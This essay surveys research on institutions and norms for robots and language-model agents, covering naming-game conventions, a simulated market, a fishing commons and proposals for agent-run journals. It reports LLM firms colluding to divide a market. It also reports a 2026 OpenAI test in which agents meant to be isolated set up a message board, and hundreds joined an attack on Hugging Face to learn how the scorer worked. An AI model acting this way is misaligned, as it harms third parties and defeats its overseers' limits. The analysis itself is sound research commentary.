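The grounding has the same function as Searle's "X counts as Y in context C", since it makes the trees count as a goal during the game. It also lets a player join or leave without any change to the rules.

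A program can then check whether a grounding is *admissible*, meaning that every agent in a role can do what the role requires and the number of agents in each role is within the limits. It can also check whether a sequence of events *adheres* to the institution, meaning that it satisfies all the norms.

Suppose a robot is buying a battery from a woman called Sally. In the grounding, cash is the payment and the battery is the goods. If the robot hands over the cash and Sally hands over the battery, the events adhere to the institution of trade. If Sally takes the cash and then gives it back, both of them have given and received something, but the events do not adhere, because cash does not count as goods. The program can also use this method to plan, by looking for a sequence of actions that satisfies the norms.

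In the demonstration, a runner had to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word beginning with each one, while a catcher gave chase. Two robots played first, and then a child replaced the robot runner. In the formal model, only the role grounding had to change, to assign the role of runner to the child instead of the robot.

The physical change was probably less simple. The catcher followed its target using tags in the floor and a tag reader, which a robot carried underneath and a person could wear in a special shoe. The model also assumed that people could perform all the behaviours, which removed the need to check whether the child could read the letters. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* reports no measurements of how well either game went.

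The meaning of a norm also depends heavily on the grounding. In this game, "the catcher must catch the runner" required only that a behaviour counting as catching was active at least once. Following was that behaviour, so the robot would have met its obligation by following the child for a moment without ever reaching her. Designers who reuse an institution in a new setting therefore have to reconsider what its words mean there.

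Each agent in the model can have only one role, which would be awkward in a hospital where a nurse is also running the shift and training a student. Tomic and his co-authors also leave overlapping institutions for later work, such as when children play a game at school and both sets of rules apply. In other work published in 2018, Alicja Wasik, Tomic and their colleagues used institutions to turn social norms into constraints on how robots and people cooperate. They asked people to evaluate the results, but in an arranged experiment, which is still very different from a working ward.

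### One robot on two kinds of ward

In 2008, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi published an ethnographic study of a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum units, which care for women who have just given birth, made the robot part of their routine and social life, while staff on the medical units resisted it.

Mutlu and Forlizzi trace this difference to the patients, whose needs shaped the staff's workflow, goals and use of space. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions. They felt that the drawbacks of using the robot outweighed the benefits, and it often broke down in their busy, cluttered corridors.

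The institutional models cover some of these problems better than others.

| Problem on the medical units | Closest feature in the models | What the feature leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, cluttered corridors | The length of the corridor and the number of robots | People and objects that follow no program |
| Interruptions | Conditions for starting and ending an institution | What the interrupted person was doing |
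| Costs greater than benefits | The assembler's fee | Costs that vary between wards, and people who can refuse to pay them |

Designers using Tomic's model for this hospital could have decided that the robot stopping at the nurses' desk and announcing its arrival would count as delivering something. This grounding would have been admissible both on units that welcomed the robot and on units that resisted it, since the robot could do this on either. A plan that included it would have satisfied the norm that the robot must deliver. The model would therefore have produced the same result for both kinds of unit.

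The designers could add a norm against interrupting a nurse who is with a patient. The model can represent such a norm, and a planner could take it into account if the robot could detect when it applied. But somebody would first have to discover that interruptions matter much more on one unit than on the other. Petracca and Gallagher's advice to look for norms in practice is useful because the hospital's written rules might be identical for both units.

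The study covers one hospital and robots that are now nearly two decades old. Better navigation could reduce breakdowns in cluttered corridors, but it would not by itself make interruptions more welcome or the division of work fairer.

Robots can also change the roles that these models take as given. Michael Barrett, Eivor Oborn, Wanda Orlikowski and JoAnne Yates (2012) found that introducing dispensing robots into hospital pharmacies altered the relations between three occupational groups, with contradictory effects on their skills, status and job boundaries. A designer who listed the pharmacy's roles beforehand and assigned one to the robot would have missed how the other roles changed.

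Such changes need not be harmful. The sociologist Janet Vertesi studied the team behind NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers and found that the two rovers helped its members create and maintain order in their group. That team had organised its work around the rovers from the beginning, whereas the hospital's staff had to fit a robot into work they were already doing.

The resistance on the medical units fits one concept in institutional robotics, the permission that every role depends on. In the corridor experiment, the robots were programmed to stop when a regulator told them to, so every robot gave this permission. Hospital staff can withhold it by ignoring the robot or declining to use it. Silva and Lima's group has suggested extending the Petri nets so that a robot follows each institution only with a certain probability. Researchers could then test how much disobedience a system can tolerate,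 but a fixed probability would not explain why staff on one unit resisted a robot that staff on another had made part of their routine.

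## Experiments with rules for groups of AI agents

Pereira had to program his robots to obey a traffic regulator. With agents built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, the designer can write a rule in ordinary English in the *prompt*, the text a model receives before it answers. But a model may not follow such a rule, and a group of models may converge on rules that nobody wrote.

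### A letter that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a naming game, usually in groups of 24. In each interaction, a program picked two agents at random, and each agent named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions. The prompt did not mention a group or reward agreement across one.

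The study used four older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70B versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Every group contained copies of a single model. Groups of each model converged on one letter, and all except the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also converged, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. These agents saw only their own partners' choices, whereas Caldas and Coelho's imitators could see everybody's.

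Bias as well as chance affected which letter won. When the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A, because single agents strongly prefer it. More surprisingly, when the only choices were Q and M, groups ended up favouring one of them even though agents with no history picked the two about equally often. The table shows how this happened with Llama 3.1.

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it plays M next |
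|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| It played M and its partner played M | 99% |
| It played Q and its partner played Q | 0.3% |
| Two mismatches, in which it played M and then Q | 85% |
| Two mismatches, in which it played Q and then M | 55% |

After two mismatches, an agent that treated the letters alike would be equally likely to return to its first letter whether that letter was M or Q. These agents returned to M 85 per cent of the time but to Q only 45 per cent. Across the eight most likely memories, their third choice was M an average of 56 per cent of the time. Agents that played M then met more partners that also played it, so the small bias grew until it decided the outcome.

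A designer who tested an agent with no history would therefore miss the bias. The designer could still find it without running a whole group, by giving one agent many invented histories, because the bias lies in how each agent responds to what it remembers.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held its convention. Once everyone used one letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The favoured letter was harder to displace, and Llama 3.1 groups that started on the other letter abandoned it even when no opposing agents were added. Someone who wanted to change a group's convention might therefore need very few agents, depending on the model and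 the letter.

### Whether the models remembered the game

The naming game is well known in social science, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models were reproducing conventions from that data. They gave a model the game's prompt and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. The model identified the game as a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful choice and predicted rapid agreement.

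In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that this prediction was about two players. When they asked several models whether they faced one player or a population, the models always answered one player. Advice that suits a pair can prevent agreement in a group, because different pairs will settle on different letters.

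In the two-letter game, for example, if every agent keeps its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch, a mismatched pair swaps letters. The number of agents using each letter therefore never changes. The agents behaved almost exactly like this after their first interaction, so the eventual consensus must have come from how they used longer memories.

The reply also argues that models repeating a remembered outcome would not have given way to a committed minority, and that Llama 3.1 would not have abandoned an established letter by itself. These are good reasons to reject the idea that the models remembered the outcome, but they don't rule out that training taught the models to repeat what works and copy a partner after a failure. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that possibility and regard it as a natural inference from the prompt. People also bring such habits to a new game,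 so this seems a weak objection to calling the result a convention.

The prompt may also have contributed, because the experimenters asked the model to predict the next move of a player who wants points "conditional on the behavior of their co-player", which encourages adaptation. The results held when the experimenters varied the wording and the letters.

Another reason to doubt that the agents have a convention is that Lewis's definition requires everyone in a group to expect the others to conform, and agents who think they have only one partner cannot expect this. In this respect they are more like the speckled wood butterflies than like drivers, even though the group's behaviour looks like a convention from outside.

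### A written ban and an outside regulator

In the naming game, agents can agree on any letter without harming anyone. But businesses that coordinate can harm their customers, and the law often forbids it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used a simulated market to compare two ways of imposing such a ban on language models.

One approach, called a *constitution*, puts a fixed text in each model's prompt that forbids certain conduct. (This is different from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method.) The other, called an *institution*, operates outside the models. It monitors what they do, penalises violations and lets offenders regain good standing, and its designers can revise it without retraining any model. The argument for it is that a model told to maximise profit may ignore a written prohibition, but a fine changes which action is profitable.

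The market was a *Cournot* game, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. There were two firms and two products. In an earlier experiment that the study set out to replicate, a product's price was 100 minus half its total output, and each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50.

| | Each firm makes | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
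| The firms compete | 46.7 of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| They divide the market | 60 of its cheaper product and none of the other | 70 | 1,800 |

If one firm then broke the arrangement by making 20 units of its rival's product, it would earn 2,000 in that round and the rival would earn only 1,200. Dividing the market is therefore a cooperation problem for the firms, and customers pay more when the firms solve it. In the earlier experiment, language models did so without communicating directly.

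Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rule. In the second, the prompt contained the constitution, which banned collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. In the third, the firms operated under the institution. The firms were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, making six pairings, and each pairing was run 15 times under each regime. The market, the price history given to the models and the notes they kept for themselves worked the same way in all three regimes.

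### How the institution worked

The institution's rules are in a public file that the researchers call a *governance graph*. It lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended, with routes back to active. One program, the Oracle, checks the public figures for patterns such as specialisation or firms changing output together. Another, the Controller, moves firms between states only as the file permits and records each move in a permanent log. Neither program changes the quantities a firm proposes unless the firm is suspended, in which case it produces nothing.

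Fines are 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that behaves well for two rounds earns a credit towards a lower fine. This resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions. Every part of the scheme is enforcement except suspension, which is regimentation.

As at Ostrom's canal, the expected penalty has to match the gain from cheating. In the example, the gain is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 per round. The lowest fine would take 630 from a profit of 1,800, so if each fine covered a single round, it would deter the firm only if the chance of having to pay were at least 56 per cent. For the highest fine, a 20 per cent chance would be enough.

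The researchers measured collusion by comparing each run with what competing firms would do. They looked at how far each firm specialised and how unequally the firms shared each market, then assigned a tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). Their concentration index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. In the example, it rises from 0.54 when the firms compete to 1 when they divide the markets completely, an increase of 86 per cent. Any increase above 80 per cent counts as severe.

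| | No rule | Constitution | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The average tier was lower with the institution in all six pairings. The constitution's effects were inconsistent. Pairs of Grok-4 Fast colluded less with it (2.40, down from 3.20), but pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more (3.60, up from 2.93).

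The institution imposed 427 fines over 90 runs, and in 81 of those runs it took some action against a firm. The threat of penalties alone therefore seldom deterred firms, and firms that changed their behaviour more often did so after a warning or fine.

### What the fines may not explain

The regimes differed in wording as well as in penalties. In the institution regime, a firm under review received a notice each round with its current status and advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm that took this advice would automatically score lower for collusion. The constitution banned specialisation, but it also told each firm to choose the quantities that would maximise its own profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not include a fourth regime with the same notices but no fines, which could have separated the effect of the advice from that of the penalties. They tried several versions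 of the institution before choosing one for the main runs, but describe no similar search for a better constitution.

A run also scores 0 if both firms cut their output of both products by the same proportion, which raises prices but leaves specialisation and market shares unchanged. Profits were 16 per cent lower under the institution than with no rule, which suggests that the firms did not simply switch to this strategy. This evidence is weak, because fines also reduce profits.

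Recall from textbooks is a smaller concern, because all three regimes used the same game. Knowing the game cannot by itself explain why the results differed, and a model that reproduced the standard solution would have competed. The models may still have recognised the language of a regulator and acted the way they had read regulated firms act. Even so, a short ban was not enough for these three models, while a combination of fines, personal notices and advice made a large difference. The experiment does not show which part of the combination was responsible.

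### Changing the rules or buying a better model

A more capable model might have colluded better in that market. But when a group fails because its members make mistakes or lack information, a better model is the obvious alternative to a new rule. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares using better models with adding rules.

Han uses "institution" to mean rules about who sees which information, which reports the group accepts, how it keeps its shared record, and how it presents that record to whoever makes the decision. These rules are closer to office procedures than to money or marriage. Han does not count giving agents extra attempts at a task as an institution.

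Han first compares a smaller model that is given the rule with a larger model that does the same task without it, where both make the same number of model calls. Han then keeps the procedure but breaks the signal it relies on, for example by making agents' credentials uninformative. The gain is attributed to the rule only if it disappears when the signal is broken, since any extra structure in the prompt might have helped.

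In one task, 16 cards each hold a clue about which of 12 answers is correct, and each worker sees only a few cards. A rule requires workers to copy out their clues, and the system checks each copy against the card and adds the valid clues to a shared table. Llama 3.1 8B with this rule beat Llama 3.3 70B without it by 58 percentage points. The gain depended on how many of the decisive clues reached the table.

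| Arrangement | Decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 workers with 2 cards each | 36% | 26% |
| 3 workers with 4 cards each | 76% | 96% |
| 4 workers with 4 cards each | 100% | 100% |

An agent cannot use a clue it never receives, however well it reasons. But the rule also reduced the reasoning required, because the full table left only one possible answer.

Rules also did better in another task, where several reports repeated the same misleading cue. Voting and debate preserved the error because the agents all relied on the same mistake. A rule that checked every report against the original record beat the larger model by 68 points.

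### Where the rule stops helping

Some of these advantages vanished with better models. Han tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on three tasks: tracking information as it changed, sending questions to the right expert and dealing with unreliable reports. A working rule helped Claude no more than a broken one on any task, because Claude could do the same work from the raw information. Gemini needed less help than before, while DeepSeek still benefited a good deal. Han ran only ten matched trials for each model and task, so the ranking of these models is uncertain. The finding that rules can lose their advantage is more secure, since Han also found that a trained program selected relevant passages better than a hand-written rule.

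A rule is also useless if nobody can check the facts it depends on. Han simulated agents who could gain by making false reports. Auditing a tenth of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent, a larger gain than came from making the agents' private information more accurate. When audits could not identify false reports, penalties had no effect at any of the four sizes tested.

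The cheating agents in that simulation were simple programs. When Llama and Mistral models took over as reporters, they never lied in 2,400 decisions, so Han could not test whether audits deter language models. The finding that a capable model can replace a rule therefore comes mostly from agents trying to get the right answer. It gives little reason to think that a more capable model would stop dividing a market when doing so is profitable.

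Han controls for wording better than the market study does. In one test, rejecting a false report left the deciding model with the same prompt as if the report had never existed. Rejecting false reports this way raised accuracy by 50 points over checking only their format, so clearer wording cannot explain the gain. The clue cards were invented for the experiment, so models could not have memorised the answers, though they may have seen some of the published question sets that Han used for other tests. A more serious limitation is that Han built most of the tasks around faults that a rule could repair. The results show that such repairs work, but not how often real groups of agents need them.

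### Villagers who vote on their own rules

The experimenters wrote the rules in both of these studies, but Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let the agents write them. Ten agents play villagers who fish in a shared lake. In each round they decide how hard to fish, may punish one another, and can see other villagers' effort and accumulated payoff. Each villager then proposes a policy in plain English, and they vote for one, which goes into every agent's prompt for the next round.

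The lake holds up to 300 fish. If *R* fish remain after a round's fishing, the stock grows by *rR*(1 − *R*/300) before the next round, where *r* is the growth rate. Growth is largest when the lake is half full. The maximum is 45 fish a round, or 4.5 per villager, at the higher growth rate of 0.6, and 15 fish, or 1.5 per villager, at the lower rate of 0.2. The villagers do not know this formula and have to learn from results what the lake can support. A run ends when the stock collapses, a villager starves or 50 rounds have passed.

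Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs in each condition. When fish grew back quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. In further runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, they removed voting, villagers' ability to see each other's results, or both.

| What the villagers had | Average rounds survived |
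|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Other villagers' results only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The last figure is inferred from the overall average of 21.0, assuming equal numbers of runs. Voting therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, and seeing who had prospered may have made the results worse, possibly because the villagers who do best in the short run are the ones who overfish, so imitating them damages the lake. But voting did not help every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

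The policies suggest that the agents were learning. In examples from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, the villagers first recommended maximum effort. DeepSeek-R1 had reduced this to 0.6 of the maximum by round 10, and GPT-4o had done so by round 30. A fishing village is a stock example of the overuse of a commons, so the models' training data surely covered the danger. But if the agents had only been repeating that data, they would probably have recommended restraint from the start.

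By round 40, a DeepSeek-R1 policy also included a request for villagers to pay part of their earnings into a common fund, according to their ability. Villagers had no way to transfer anything in the simulation, so this could never become what Ostrom calls a working rule.

The prompts still tell agents that the community has a shared policy and ask them to update it, so the study cannot show whether agents would think of making rules unprompted. Each agent also begins with a written attitude, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". These attitudes affected the final norms in a run less than the choice of model did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be sensitive to prompt design.

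### Agents that organised themselves at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents began to organise themselves unprompted during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

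These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they shared an interest in finding a way to pass anyway. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked.

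The agents soon divided up the work. The agent that started the board handed over to a successor, which decided there was too much duplicated effort and sent hundreds of assignments to others. While this coordinator was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that received them often passed parts on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams.

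The agents also developed shared terms for managing the work, including HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". These seem to do more than the letters in the naming game, because a veto is only useful if others accept that it should stop them, and naming an owner lets the rest know whose job something is. The coordinator's position also had one feature of a role, since it passed from one agent to another. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the group, which a purely selfish player of the envelope game would not have done.

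No prompt had told the agents to form an organisation. The terms they used are common in accounts of how people run projects and probably came from the training text. The idea of having a coordinator may have come from there too, but the agents still had to apply the terms and the idea to a situation their designers had tried to prevent. The transcripts also show agents joining the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Knowing about a limit was not enough to make them respect it, as with the constitution in the market study.

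This was an incident, not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show whether the coordinator or the shared terms made the group more effective, or whether other models would have done the same. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data omit a small part of the activity.

The arrangement lasted only a few days, so calling it an institution requires a loose sense of "lasting". But it continued beyond its first members' initial plans. OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of these found the board and joined projects that earlier agents had organised.

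## Whether lessons from human institutions hold for artificial agents

The agents on OpenAI's message board passed the coordinator's job from one to another, much as a school crossing patrol hands over to a substitute. It is tempting to conclude that what economists and sociologists have learned from canals and councils will help people govern such agents. Set out in full, the argument for that conclusion has four premises:

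- Rules shape what a group achieves, even when its members stay the same.
- Artificial agents face the kinds of problem that human institutions solve.
- Whatever makes rules effective among people has a counterpart in machines.
- The institution serves ends that people may legitimately set.

If the first three are true, designers can expect borrowed rules to work. The fourth bears on whether anyone should want them to.

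### Markets full of random traders

Some of the clearest evidence that rules matter comes from *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993), which studied a double auction filled with random traders. Economists often judge such a market by its *allocative efficiency*, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders realise.

Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that he taught a course on trading programs after the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computer trading. His students first traded by keyboard. Theory predicted prices of $82 to $86, and theirs soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one too. He and Gode wrote a one-line program in which a seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer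 bid a random price between zero and what the item was worth to it.

A market of twelve copies of the program realised about 99 per cent of the possible gains, the same as the students. Gode and Sunder assumed a bug had caused this and spent months looking for it. They found and fixed many bugs, but the result did not change.

A simplified case shows how a rule can have such a large effect. Suppose one item is for sale and costs its seller nothing. It is worth $100 to Ada and less to each person in a large crowd. If the seller picks a buyer at random, somebody in the crowd will almost certainly get it. Now suppose the highest bid wins and the bidder must honour it. Everyone bids a random amount between zero and what the item is worth to them. In a large crowd somebody will bid close to their maximum, so Ada wins only when she bids more than the item is worth to anyone in the crowd.

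| Value to each person in the crowd | Average value realised if a random buyer gets the item | Average value realised if the highest bid wins |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $91 |
| $50 | $50 | $75 |
| $90 | $90 | $91 |

When the crowd's value is $50, Ada wins half the time, and the average is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. This is the worst case, because a crowd with a lower value outbids Ada less often, and less is lost when a crowd with a higher value outbids her. The bidders are equally mindless under both rules, but the lowest possible average rises from almost nothing to 75 per cent of the maximum. Sunder reports that letting sellers post prices as well raises this minimum to 81 per cent, if the market collects everyone's offers before matching them.

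In *Markets as Artifacts*, Sunder connects these results with Herbert Simon's remark that people can simulate a system without an adequate theory of its components. This would help anyone writing rules for AI agents, since nobody has an adequate theory of how these agents decide.

### A rule of the market or a habit of the traders

The result is less general than it first appeared. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the random traders' average price can be far from the predicted price when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. They could calculate the size of the error in advance, and called the earlier finding an artefact of the experimental set-up. Their own "zero-intelligence-plus" traders also bid partly at random but learned a little from experience, and their results were much closer to those of human traders. This criticism is about prices,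 and a market can realise most of the gains from trade even while its prices fluctuate.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute Gode and Sunder's treatment of the ban on loss-making offers as part of the market's discipline. A market's organisers can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has brought, but not from bidding more than the item is worth to her, because they don't know that value. To enforce the ban, they would have to question her, search her and confiscate her spare cash. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban describes how sensible traders behave. Random traders without it do not trade efficiently, so the 99 per cent efficiency is partly due to the traders' behaviour.

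They also argue that prices do not converge even with the ban. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in the random simulations, 1.70 among people, and 1.74 with a program that formed simple beliefs about which offers others would accept.

They seem right about the ban, but the comparison in Ada's case still holds, because nobody there bids at a loss under either rule. This supports a modest form of the premise. Changing the rules can greatly alter what the same traders achieve, but it does not follow that the traders hardly matter.

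### Language models in a double auction

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that if good rules can get efficient results from the random traders, rules matter even more when the traders are software whose aims and strategies may be opaque. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put language models into a double auction modelled on the economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments with people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. Theory predicted six trades a round at $2.00. The researchers ran the five-round market ten times for each model.

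| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Spread of prices around $2.00 in round 5 | Share of possible gains, worst and best rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 58%, 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 36%, 67% |

In an efficient round the traders would have gained $7.50 in total, but in GPT-5.4's worst round they gained about $2.70. Most agents improved on the best standing offer one cent at a time. Gemini's agents would accept an offer while bids and asks were still about 50 cents apart, but GPT-5.4's usually waited until the gap had almost closed, and the round often ended first. Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might have produced more trades.

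Random traders lack this patience and often make generous offers by accident. That may be why they did so well, though the two markets differed too much to compare their percentages directly. In this study, all three models had the same rules and prompts, yet their results varied widely. This is evidence against the bolder lesson. Rules have to suit the participants, and a rule that works for people or random traders may not suit agents that hold out for the last cent. A minimum step of ten cents might get these agents trading sooner, but this was not tested.

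### Problems that carry over and problems that do not

Artificial agents do face some problems familiar from human institutions. Groups of language models have overfished a simulated lake, and research agents may soon overload peer review, which poses the same cooperation problem as keeping watch on a canal. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that every scientific paper creates work for reviewers, while scientists gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. Agents can write papers much faster than people can, but careful reviewing does not increase to match.

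Other human institutions solve problems that agents may not have. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, observe that a service contract ties together a lasting provider, the provider's skill, a duty to do the work and a claim to payment. This makes sense for plumbers, because nobody can instantly copy a plumber's skill to someone else. But people can copy an AI agent's skill without its account or past contracts.

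Money may be another case. Gurney and Morstatter cite the economist Narayana Kocherlakota's result that a sufficiently complete memory can replace it. A potter takes coins from a stranger partly because the baker cannot know whom she has supplied. Agents that could all consult a reliable record of who had done what for whom might manage without coins. They would still compete for computing time, and somebody would have to check the record.

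So the second premise holds for some institutions but is doubtful for others. A designer who wants to borrow an institution should first find out what problem it solved for people and whether the agents have that problem.

### Punishing an agent that can be replaced

Graduated sanctions do not work on an agent that can return under a new name, because each offence is treated as its first. Bans have the same weakness. Suppose an agent gains 20 more by breaking a rule than by keeping it, the monitor catches half of all breaches, and a banned agent loses 100. The expected penalty is 50, which is enough to deter. But if the agent can replace its account for 5, it loses only 5 from a ban, and the expected penalty falls to 2.50, which is less than the gain from breaking the rule.

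Reputation also works less well if an agent can discard a bad name, or if somebody can change the model or instructions behind a good one overnight. Törnberg proposes holding operators accountable, meaning the identifiable people or organisations that run the agents, and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it used. An operator with a hundred agents then has a single record, which launching another agent does not erase. This also avoids the question of whether an agent minds being punished, because the punishment falls on the operator, who does mind.

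People also change their names, and companies dissolve to escape debts, so the difference from human institutions is one of degree. The reply holds only if the operator can be found and can control its agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, the operator, OpenAI, was easy to identify, but it had meant its agents to work in isolation.

### Reviewers that make the same mistake

Juries, panels and peer reviewers are useful because one member may notice what another missed. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain error. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them miss it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 per cent. If all three are copies of one model and miss the same things, the chance is 20 per cent, and the editor learns no more from their agreement than from a single review.

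Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each verdict before the reviewers see one another's. This is sensible, but he does not test it. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. If they do, the true figure would lie between 10.4 and 20 per cent. An editor could check this by planting known errors in papers and counting how often two reviewers miss the same ones.

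### Whether a machine can recognise an obligation

In Searle's account, a role depends on people's ability to share attitudes such as "we intend" (*collective intentionality*) and to act on obligations. If machines can do neither, a role among them may be only a signal that triggers a programmed response.

Silva and colleagues thought that their own corridor robots probably had no genuine collective intentionality. Robots can likewise play football without understanding what a match is or intending to win it together. But Silva and colleagues argue that intentionality comes in degrees, using an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A honeybee's dance corresponds to a place and sends other bees there, although the bees do not know what the dance is about. For Millikan, the dance has this meaning because of how it evolved. Silva and colleagues suggest that robots could acquire a comparable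 history through artificial evolution, or by learning together from rewards.

Silva and colleagues say much the same about obligations. People can recognise that a law is in force, think it illegitimate and disobey it. Current robots can't fully do this, but the researchers imagine one that at first follows a rule only some of the time and, after enough learning, always follows it.

The reply is more convincing for intentions than for obligations. A robot that has learned to comply every time because compliance was rewarded has a reliable habit. People can see a rule as binding while remaining free to break it, and making a robot more reliable does not bring it closer to that ability. It is harder to say whether language models have it. The OpenAI agents that knowingly went beyond their tasks seem to have recognised a limit, but we cannot tell from their transcripts whether they recognised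 it as a person would.

Designers of institutions can do much of their work without settling this question. A fine can change what a firm's agent does whether or not the agent understands fines, and researchers can measure the change. The question matters for conduct that nobody monitors, where human institutions rely on people believing they ought to comply.

### Seven principles and a journal

Three proposals from 2026 specify institutions for artificial agents, but none reports an experiment on whether its rules make agents behave better.

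Törnberg derives seven principles by taking problems that social scientists have studied in human groups and asking what changes when the members are AI agents. He draws on research into shared resources, organisations and how groups arrive at reliable knowledge, and applies the principles to scientific publishing.

| Principle | Some of the work behind it | What it could mean for a journal run by agents |
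|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Mancur Olson on free-riding; Ostrom on commons | Operators must review papers before they can submit any |
| Accountable authority | Ostrom; Helen Longino on criticism in science | Editors keep their posts by performing well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch on organisations | One decision on whether a paper is sound, another on how much attention it deserves |
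| Independent perspectives | Longino; Kevin Zollman on how too much communication can bring premature consensus | Reviewers come from different operators and model families |
| Criticism and correction | Longino; Robert Merton on the norms of science | Replications earn rewards, and the record shows whether a claim still stands |
| Human direction | Ostrom on levels of rules; Philip Kitcher on science and democracy | People set research goals, and agents choose how to pursue them |
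| Learning and adaptation | Ostrom; Donald Campbell on reforms as experiments | People compare alternative rules and revise them |

Törnberg's example is MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that implements the first five principles. It keeps its rules in a machine-readable file and its decisions in a public log. Törnberg discloses that he designed and operates the journal, and he reports no results from it. The journal shows that these principles can be made into working rules, but it is not yet known whether they improve the science.

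The rule on reciprocal contributions shows what a trial would need to test. Operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them by submitting their own. If every paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, an operator that submits 1,000 papers has to supply 3,000 reviews. The journal would have enough reviews, but it could easily run short of good ones, since an agent can produce 3,000 superficial reviews in an afternoon. Törnberg recognises this danger, along with collusion between operators, and suggests reviewing the reviews. That could add three more reviews per paper, and the agents writing them would have the same incentive to be superficial.

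He proposes to test such rules by giving matched groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Researchers can rarely do this with people, because villages with different rules also differ in their members and histories. The test is the most useful part of his proposal, because it would provide evidence about the agents themselves in place of an argument from analogy.

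### Sixteen functions and a checklist

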